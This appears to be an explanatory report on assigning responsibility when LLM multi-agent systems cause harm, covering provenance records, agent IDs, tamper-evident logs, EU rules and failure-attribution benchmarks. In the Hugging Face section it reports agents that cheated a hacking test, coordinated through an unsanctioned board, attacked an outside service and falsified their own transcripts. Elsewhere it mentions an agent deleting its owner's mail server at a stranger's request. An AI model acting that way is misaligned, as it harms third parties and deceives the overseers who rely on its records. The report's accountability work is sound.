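# Accountability and responsibility attribution when LLM multi-agent systems cause harm

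## The question, and what Hu et al. said about it

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that generates text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose and take actions, such as searching files, calling other software or messaging another agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the agent's work as a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents whose outputs feed into one another. When such a system harms someone, it can be hard to establish which agent caused the harm and which company is accountable for it.

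Up to four parties build and use a multi-agent system. The developer trains and supplies the underlying model. The integrator builds the system from models and tools, writes each agent's instructions, and decides which agent passes work to which. The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, runs the finished system for its own purposes. The user makes the request that starts a particular run. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, an AI lab that builds agents on its own model and uses them internally is the developer, integrator and operator.

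### A deleted photo archive

Suppose a storage company runs a clean-up team of three agents. Two scanning agents look for abandoned files, and a mark from either one is enough to propose deletion. A checking agent then approves or refuses. Both scanning agents wrongly mark a private customer's photo archive as abandoned, the checking agent approves, and the archive is deleted. Recovering the data costs $6,000. The storage company is the operator. A second company, the integrator, built the team, and a third, the developer, trained the model that all three agents use. There is no separate user, because the storage company runs the clean-up for itself.

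"Who is responsible?" combines three questions here: which act caused the loss, who deserves blame for it, and who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate the customer or bear a penalty. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these senses in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They also keep a fourth sense from Hart, role-responsibility, which covers the tasks and duties attached to a position before anything has gone wrong.

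Under the familiar but-for test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The checking agent's approval passes this test, because the photos would still be there if it had refused. Both scanning agents' marks fail, because either mark alone would have triggered the proposal. On this test, then, the two agents that made the original mistake caused nothing. The result also depends on a setting that the integrator chose. If the team had needed two marks to propose a deletion, the same two errors would have led to the same loss, but each mark would count as a but-for cause.

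Porter and colleagues suggest a looser test, which lawyers call NESS. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm. Under the team's rules, one mark plus the approval is enough for the harm, but neither is enough alone, so each scanning agent's mark counts as a cause, and so does the approval. The test doesn't rank causes, and measuring how much each one contributed takes a separate calculation.

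A cause can also come before the agents' acts. If one flaw in the shared model produced both wrong marks, then without the flaw there would have been no marks and no deletion. The flaw would be a but-for cause of the deletion, even though neither mark is one.

Porter and colleagues argue that someone deserves blame only if they were a cause of the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. They exclude AI systems because, they argue, these systems cannot choose to act otherwise. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person either. So the three clean-up agents can be causes of the deletion, but blame and liability have to fall on people or companies.

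Which people or companies is a harder matter, and a real deletion shows how quickly the candidates multiply. For Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a set of agents that had email accounts and broad control of their own machines. One agent deleted its owner's mail server at the request of somebody else, without the owner's knowledge. The candidates for fault were:

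- the person who asked;
- the agent;
- the owner, who had not configured access controls;
- the framework's developers, who had allowed unrestricted access;
- the model's provider, whose training had left the agent open to this kind of escalation.

Shapira and colleagues leave the question open. They observe that psychology, philosophy and law would each answer it differently.

In practice, blame often falls on the human closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but the company also had well-documented engineering failures, and only the driver was held criminally liable.

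Liability also requires a cause, and the law adds other conditions, such as a breached duty of care. The law does not always require anyone to identify which individual made the mistake. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites as a precedent for groups of agents corporate law, which assigns liability to the firm as a single legal entity and not to its employees. The customer might therefore recover the $6,000 without anybody learning why either scanning agent went wrong. Even after reconstructing the whole run, an investigator might not know who should pay.

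### What Hu et al. proposed

In a February 2025 position paper, *Towards a Responsible LLM-empowered Multi-Agent Systems*, Hu, Dong and colleagues at the universities of Liverpool and Southampton argue that the unpredictability of single agents compounds when agents interact. They also argue that existing safeguards, most of them designed for one model at a time, do not transfer to multi-agent systems. They want measurable agreement between agents, measures of uncertainty for each agent and for the whole system, and a moderator to oversee the system as it runs.

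Hu and colleagues address accountability mostly in one paragraph, which proposes runtime monitoring together with a provenance framework. Provenance is a record of where a piece of information or a decision came from and what it passed through. The framework would monitor the system continuously, "tracking information flow and decision origins", and would adjust its scrutiny to risk, trust and reputation. Its main purpose is to catch bad information while the system is still running. Hu and colleagues criticise existing methods for detecting collusion between agents because these rely on reading the logs afterwards. They do not specify what a provenance record must contain, who should keep it, or how an investigator would use it to find a cause.

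The moderator checks the agents' results against the measures of agreement and uncertainty. It combines symbolic rules with formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), and it steers the agents back towards agreement when they diverge. All three agents agreed in the photo archive case, so an agreement score would not have helped, but a measure of uncertainty might have if the scanning agents had reported low confidence in their marks.

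Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) revised their paper in October and retitled it *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*. The revision defines responsibility as a property of the whole system, a "lifecycle-wide capacity to maintain continuous agreement with human values" while the system achieves its goals, backed by metrics that people can verify and trace. It keeps the provenance proposal almost unchanged but turns the moderator into a joint layer, in which AI handles routine monitoring and humans handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases.

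The revision also assigns people a role at each of four stages. During design, regulators turn ethical principles into technical specifications and set the limits of what is acceptable. During development, experts build in the safety guarantees and the checks on uncertainty and agreement. At deployment, evaluators test whether the system performs in the real world and meets users' needs. During maintenance, monitors watch for new patterns of behaviour and adapt the system.

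Hu and colleagues then rate ten kinds of application, from software development to financial trading, on agreement, uncertainty, security and governance. None has any security support. Only one, the simulation of societies, has full governance support; five have partial support and four have none. These ratings are the authors' judgements, each with a line of explanation, and they support the complaint that builders of multi-agent systems have mostly relied on prompting and hoped it would work. None of the four criteria directly covers whether anyone could trace a failure to its source.

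Neither version divides liability among agent, developer and operator. In both papers, "responsible" mostly means "well-behaved" and seldom "answerable". This is closest to what Porter and colleagues call responsibility as a virtue, a settled disposition to take care. The October version lists accountability among human-centred qualities such as ethical awareness and reflexivity, and its four stages roughly outline role-responsibility. But the stages assign work to "evaluators" and "monitors" without specifying which company employs them or what happens if they fail. If nobody had tested the clean-up team on real customer files, the scheme would show that a step was missing, but not whether the storage company or the integrator was obliged to carry it out.

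### Why several agents make it harder

It was hard to assign blame for software failures long before LLMs. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits Helen Nissenbaum's account of "many hands", in which no one person at a company is responsible for every decision about its software, separate groups write separate modules, and the finished system often relies on code from elsewhere. As a result, the most visible cause of a failure may be far from where anyone made a decision.

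Machine learning adds unpredictability. In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for harm by a machine whose behaviour its manufacturer could not foresee, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies both ideas to LLM agents. Porter and colleagues reject the conclusion that responsibility can disappear, and insist that it must trace back to people and institutions. Much of this disagreement is about what had to be foreseeable. The developer could surely have predicted that its model would sometimes misjudge a file, even though it could not have predicted that this archive would vanish.

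Errors can also spread between agents. Hu and colleagues warn that one agent's false statement can become another's valid input and gain credibility through repeated validation. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents may store an unverified claim and use it again later. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in systems built with six popular multi-agent frameworks. They planted one false notice, a plausible but outdated message about a change of data source, in the instructions of each system's entry agent. In five of the six, every agent ended up repeating the notice or relying on it, including, in some systems, an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

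Xie and colleagues model the spread of an error between agents as an infection. If each neighbour that has adopted the error passes it on with probability β in a given round, an agent with k such neighbours adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)^k. They fitted β at 0.37 for teams with decentralised, mesh-like communication. An agent in such a team has a 37% chance of adopting the error with one infected neighbour, about 60% with two, and 75% with three. The formula treats neighbours as independent influences, so repetition counts as new evidence even when every copy comes from the same source.

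Agents also reword what they pass on, which makes it difficult to trace the final failure to the original mistake. The damage depends heavily on where the error enters. In the framework LangGraph, an error planted in the supervising agent reached the whole system, while the same kind of error planted in a worker reached 9.7% of it. A supervisor's mistake may therefore be no worse in itself than a worker's, yet have about ten times the effect because of the layout the integrator chose.

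Errors do not always grow. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which models revised one another's answers in ten fields. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims (0 is best, 1 is worst) fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two findings probably differ because they involve different kinds of error. A model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it has no such knowledge to check a notice about a company's data source. A claim that a customer has abandoned an archive looks much more like the data-source notice.

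A second opinion is also worth less when it relies on the same evidence or the same model as the first. Two of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' trial each examined a suspicious email and correctly judged it fraudulent. Both had relied on a chat identity that the attacker claimed to have taken over, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The clean-up team has a similar weakness, because its checking agent runs on the same model as the scanning agents and may overlook the same problems.

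The order in which agents speak also changes the outcome. Hu and colleagues give the example of two planning agents that reach different strategies depending on which proposes first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this by changing only the speaking order in debates among three agents, one running a stronger model and two running a weaker one. When the two sides started with different answers and the debate settled on one of them, the stronger agent's answer won 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

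An agent's influence on a harmful result depends partly on its position in the sequence, and the first agent does not always have the most influence. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), three models worked in sequence, each with only a partial view of the earlier work. Their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 48% to 78% depending on their order, and results often suffered when the smallest model came last and had to produce the final answer. The same wrong answer from the same agent can therefore decide the result in one order but do no harm in another.

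Long runs make these problems worse. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a harmful action that follows 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls. A developer, an operator, a user and outside tools are all involved, and none is obviously responsible. The survey warns that attackers can design an attack to spread responsibility as widely as possible.

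Finally, no single company may see the whole run. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The clean-up team is in the easiest of these settings, since the storage company runs all three agents. Even so, the storage company may not know why the integrator let a single mark trigger a proposal, and the integrator may know little about how the developer trained the model.

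Now suppose the checking agent belonged to an outside auditing firm. The storage company's trace, its record of the run's messages and tool calls, would stop at the handoff, where one agent passes a task to another. It would show the request and the approval. Any record of what the checking agent looked at before approving would be in the auditing firm's files, if the firm had kept one.

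## Recording what each agent did

Hu and colleagues called for provenance without listing what a record should contain, but later work supplies much of that list. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a record at every point where information or authority moves, for example when an agent takes in outside data, shortens its own history to save space, or passes a task to another agent. For a handoff, the record covers the task, the origin of the inputs, the permissions passed with the task, and the result returned.

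To explain the lost archive, an investigator would need a record that gives each running agent a lasting identifier. A model name would not be enough, because both scanning agents use the same model. The record should also name the company on whose authority each agent acted. Because agents reword what they pass on, the record should include the exact message, the tool calls behind it and their results. The investigator could use those results to tell whether an agent misread good data or correctly read bad data. The record should also include the model version, since the developer may replace the model before anyone investigates, and the time of each action, so that the investigator can put them in order.

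A record of the handoff from one scanning agent to the checking agent might look like this, with invented values. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data to identify it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 4182 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Sender | Scanning agent, instance S-07 |
| Receiver | Checking agent, instance C-02 |
| Acting for | The storage company, under its clean-up policy |
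| Permission passed on | Approve or refuse this one deletion |
| Model version | 4.1 for both agents |
| Tool call and result | Looked up the account; last login 14 months ago |
| Message | "Archive 88213 is abandoned. Approve deletion?" |
| Reply | Approved, 02:14:31 |
| Hash of record 4181 | 9c41… |
| Hash of this record | e07a… |

The scanning agent found an old login date, concluded that the customer had abandoned the archive, and passed on only the conclusion. The checking agent approved the deletion without seeing the login date, unless its own records show that it also looked up the account.

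### Identity and authority

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system an ID. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history. The ID pairs a unique identifier with other information, such as the deployer's name, past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

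Those links matter because agents can start other agents. Many online services use OAuth, a protocol that lets one program act on a person's account in another. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token cannot be used to connect a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it, or to trace one agent across several services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that unique identifiers could link each action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer.

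Other parties must also be able to trust the ID. Chan and colleagues consider attackers who alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To stop an attacker from reusing a genuine ID, the system must bind the ID to the agent's output, and some existing standards for online content do something similar. These measures don't help much if someone steals the ID itself, a risk that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes.

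An ID shows which agent acted, but not whether anyone had authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that identifies the agent, sets out what it may do and in what context, and links it to the person who granted the permission. The scheme extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login protocol. If an outside auditing firm ran the checking agent, it could use such a credential to verify that a request came from the storage company, and the company could check the firm's agent in the same way.

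Credentials can also limit the authority agents delegate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that stop an agent from delegating more authority than it received. A scanning agent with permission only to propose deletions could not give another agent the power to delete. However, a model may choose the original permissions, and the cryptography would enforce them even if they were a bad choice.

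Companies have already built some of this into payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), such frameworks more broadly were still in early development in November 2025, and it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

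### Linking the records

To trace the deletion to its origin, an investigator has to join the records into a provenance graph. W3C PROV, a widely used standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a common vocabulary for such graphs. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains that the standard has three main classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible for activities). Links between them show which activity used or produced which data, and which agent was responsible.

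In the photo archive case, the login date, the two marks and the approval are entities, while the scans, the check and the deletion are activities. An investigator can trace the links back from the deletion, through the approval and the marks, to the data that each scan used. If both marks lead back to the same login date, the agents relied on the same piece of evidence.

The standard predates LLM agents, and *PROV-AGENT* extends it to cover their interactions within larger workflows. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), PROV's relations for using, generating and deriving data keep their existing meanings, but others, such as one step triggering or depending on another, need a stronger meaning than PROV gives them. PROV also has no direct way to express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that depends on the content of both. Software can log that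 a scanning agent read a login date, but somebody has to judge whether 14 months without a login supports the word "abandoned". A graph that includes links for support or contradiction therefore mixes interpretation with fact.

### Detecting changes

The storage company keeps most of these records, and it may have a motive to change them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that existing platforms for monitoring agents assume a cooperative operator. Hash-chaining offers some protection. In the simple version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each record's hash depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

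hash of record n = SHA-256(content of record n + hash of record n − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the data gives a different string. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose an employee changes "last login 14 months ago" in record 4182 to "account closed". The content then no longer matches the record's hash. If the employee recalculates that hash, the new hash doesn't match the copy in record 4183. An auditor's program can recalculate the whole chain and report the first mismatch.

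Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash too. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), such a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with an external anchor, a copy of the latest hash stored where the operator cannot alter it. For example, the storage company might send a hash to the integrator every hour. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain as the anchor, intended for disputes between organisations. It also cites a draft internet standard for agent logs that includes hash-chaining and optional signatures.

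### Privacy and cost

Detailed records put customers' data and users' identities in one place. Chan and colleagues suggest selective disclosure, so that a regulator could see a user's identity but a website could not. They concede that anyone who receives the identity could pass it on. They recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents could have a large impact, such as in financial transactions. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and personal use, which would let services reject an agent that tries to use work documents to fill in a personal form.

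Privacy may also require a company to delete old data. *aiAuthZ* calculates the hashes in its chain from digests of the content rather than from the content itself, so a company can make the content unrecoverable and still verify the chain. After erasure, the storage company could still prove that the checking agent approved the deletion, but no investigator could read the message that led to the approval.

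Storage needs look manageable. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a hash-chained log that added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that rate, a run with a thousand records would produce about half a megabyte of log data, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The full messages and files take additional space, because most records hold only a hash of the content and a pointer to it.

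### Logging duties in the EU

EU law will make some logging compulsory. *Article 12*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies identify risks and monitor the system in use. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must keep them for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

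These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them. For high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

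The clean-up team probably falls outside these rules, since deleting private files is unlike any of those uses. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not mention handoffs, agent identities or delegated authority, and it sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, found that only one of the promised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

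The duty to keep logs also covers only logs under a company's control. If an outside auditing firm ran the checking agent and held its logs, Article 26 would not require the storage company to keep them.

### Records of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows what investigators can learn from unusually rich records. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The exercises' creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

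Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Agent IDs might have shortened the delay, but an agent breaking into a service has little reason to present one.

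Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed events from OpenAI's side. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and focused on 7–13 July. They had access to over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

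OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, it supplied a larger set by searching for agents that had used the board. The wider search matters for attribution because an agent can direct others without carrying out any part of an attack itself.

The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow assignments from one agent to the next. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and its recipients often passed work on to others. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. But most of its assignments concerned ways to cheat the test, and other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Counting the agents it reached would therefore overstate its part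 in the attack.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. The Decoder reported early on that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The investigators found it harder to establish agents' identity and authority. The agents chose their own names on the board, and some impersonated others. Until their third visit, the investigators thought the coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project. OpenAI instructed agents to use only the intended method, but agents on the board also received requests from one another and may have taken these as instructions. Delegation credentials would have made it easier to tell an authorised instruction from a message by another agent.

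The records had gaps as well. The investigators searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimated from this search and the missing parts of transcripts that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly recover these in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. Wijk and colleagues also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously early on 12 July.

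Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were in small, obvious tests, and the agents' recorded reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. Hash-chaining would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system stored them. An independent record outside the agents' control might have exposed them, such as the tool-call receipts that *Agent Flight Recorder* describes in a project called ProofTrail.

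Because there was so much material to read, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They did this even though copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators warned that the model was often unreliable and might have described the agents' conduct too charitably.

Almost all the other agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query, and the role of training was largely out of scope. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in, but the investigators could not pursue this. Transcripts from July alone could not show whether the attack would have happened without that training.

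The Decoder reported that METR had earlier listed what a thorough investigation would need, including the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. The investigators at OpenAI could do neither. The agreement also limited them to seven questions and a fixed range of dates, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

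Critics praised the investigators' work but argued that the inquiry was not truly independent, because OpenAI could redact the findings and decide whether to grant access again. Some called for a law requiring AI companies to submit to outside investigation after serious incidents.

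## Finding which agent caused the harm

An investigator who has a trace of the run can attempt failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that made the run fail. Most research uses a definition from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. Under this definition, an error in a step is decisive if correcting that step alone, and letting the run continue from there, would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts, and the agent that took it is considered responsible.

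The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The paper introducing it tested three ways for a language model to find them. The model either read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it judged that a step was the decisive error, or used binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the remaining trace it judged to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

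### Tracing an error through the run

A wrong final answer may repeat a mistake from many steps earlier, so newer methods follow information from step to step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, describe one that takes only the task and the trace as inputs. It has five stages:

1. A language model shortens very long messages and works out the system's conventions, such as how one agent delegates a task to another. A simple program then links each request to its result.
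2. The method splits a long trace into segments. For each segment, the model reads the full text alongside summaries of all the others, and adds a link wherever a later step used something from an earlier one.
3. The model lists every step that may have broken a requirement of the task.
4. For each suspect step, the model traces where its information came from, and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the mistake.
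5. The model compares the suspects. It judges whether each agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether doing so would have rescued the run. It then picks one step.

In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but left out a film, and at step 19 the system answered "five" when the correct count was six. The links lead from the answer back to the table, which did contain the missing film, so the method attributes the error to step 16 rather than the retrieval. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates but removed the links from the fourth stage, accuracy in identifying the responsible step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

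*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) adds a check on how each agent used what it received. In the photo archive case, this check would judge whether the login date justified the word "abandoned". The method has separate labels for misreading a source, adopting an unverified claim, and passing on an existing error. It uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models to find the error.

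The table gives leading results from late 2026, including some on *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from the same year.

| Study | Model | Runs | Agent | Step | Correct answer supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% | Not among the inputs |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 54.0% | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | Who&When, hand-built systems | 58.6% | 31.0% | No |
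| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, hand-built systems | 82.1% | 35.7% | Not stated |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | *Who&When Pro*, text sample | 85.4% | 80.3% | Not among the inputs |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | *Who&When Pro*, one system | 84.0% | 80.9% | No |

The 82.1% for Claude Opus 5 is uncertain because it appears to come from a test set of only 28 runs, so each run is worth 3.6 points. Long runs remain hard. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 17.2% of Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in long software tasks, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps 48.7% of the time. Coming within three steps would often be enough to show a human investigator where to start reading.

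The high scores on *Who&When Pro* partly reflect how it created its 12,326 failures. It replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then injected an error, so the corrupted step is known. But the injected steps can be easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word classifier that read each step in isolation. It found the faulty step in 95% of runs from one system and 100% from another.

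In the second of those systems, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. The results in the table come from models without it, and Guo and colleagues also removed data fields that revealed the injected step. Even so, a method's performance on injected errors is a poor guide to how well it would handle mistakes agents make on their own.

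### What the trace leaves out

Who&When's traces record what agents produced but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this made at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with full traces, including each agent's inputs, its instructions and the system's design. When a model was also given the correct answer to the task, full traces raised its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent from 54% to 66%, and the responsible step from 17% to 30%. Without the correct answer, accuracy fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step.

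Even a detailed trace may not show what reached a tool. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended* (2026), human reviewers attributed 56 of 102 failures to the path between the model and the tool. A language model that read each whole trace attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model. An investigator who made the same mistake could suspect the developer when the fault was in the integrator's software.

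Most of these methods also rely on judgement about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that Who&When's annotators used expert judgement, and their own method asks a model to judge whether a correction would have worked. Neither approach reruns the system. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished trace cannot separate a cause from something that occurs alongside the failure. It proposes restoring the agent to a saved state and continuing the run with one change to its history.

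For the lost archive, an investigator could restore the system to its state just before the approval, add the login date to the scanning agent's message, and see whether the checking agent still approved. The investigator would need to repeat this test because the same model can respond differently each time. Chen and colleagues found that reruns raised accuracy in identifying the step only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. Reruns are also not always possible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reconstructed only 70 of 94 runs.

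### When reviewers blame different steps

Experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) asked three experts to review 289 runs independently and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, reviewers disagreed because one expected the agents to search the web first and another accepted starting with code.

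In and colleagues kept all these answers and ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. They then asked models to rank the steps too. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built systems and 0.79 on automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models by accepting only one answer.

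However, a method can agree with the experts without finding the cause. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* continued runs from intermediate points to test ten steps that a human annotator had blamed. The estimated chance of success did not drop at five of those steps.

Some failures have no obvious decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked every point in 596 failed runs to see whether the remaining correct actions could still achieve the goal. A step put the goal out of reach in only 66 runs. In the other 530, the agent could still have recovered at the end, so it failed because of something it never did.

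### Dividing the loss of the photo archive

The decisive-error rule gives a clear but strange answer in the photo archive case. Of the three agents' acts, only the approval is a but-for cause, so the rule assigns all the blame to the checking agent, and a benchmark would count "the scanning agents" as a wrong answer.

Now suppose the team had only one scanning agent. Correcting its mark would have saved the archive, and the mark came before the approval, so under the rule only the scanning agent would be to blame. Adding a second scanning agent that makes the same mistake clears the first one. Chen and colleagues' version of the rule avoids this reversal. They blame a later agent that fails to catch an error it was supposed to catch, so the checking agent is responsible in both teams.

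Allowing several culprits does not necessarily help. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would have made the run succeed. Correcting both marks would have saved the archive, but so would correcting the approval alone, so the scanning agents are again not held responsible. In larger groups, the single-step rule may not identify any agent as responsible. If the attack on Hugging Face would have succeeded even if any one of the agents that joined it had been absent, no single agent's conduct was decisive.

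Two older measures give every cause some weight. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other acts that would have to change for an act to become a but-for cause. For each mark, k is 1 and the degree is 1/2, because the mark would be a but-for cause if the other scanning agent had marked correctly. The approval is already a but-for cause, so its k is 0 and its degree is 1. The degrees add up to 2 rather than 1, so they can be used to rank the acts but not as shares of the $6,000.

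The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, does divide it. Start with a run in which all three agents act correctly, then introduce their errors one at a time. The agent whose error brings about the deletion takes the whole loss for that order. Its share is the average over all possible orders. With scanning agents A and B and checking agent C, there are six:

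| Order of errors | Agent whose error brings about the deletion |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The checking agent's share is 4/6, or $4,000, and each scanning agent's is 1/6, or $1,000.

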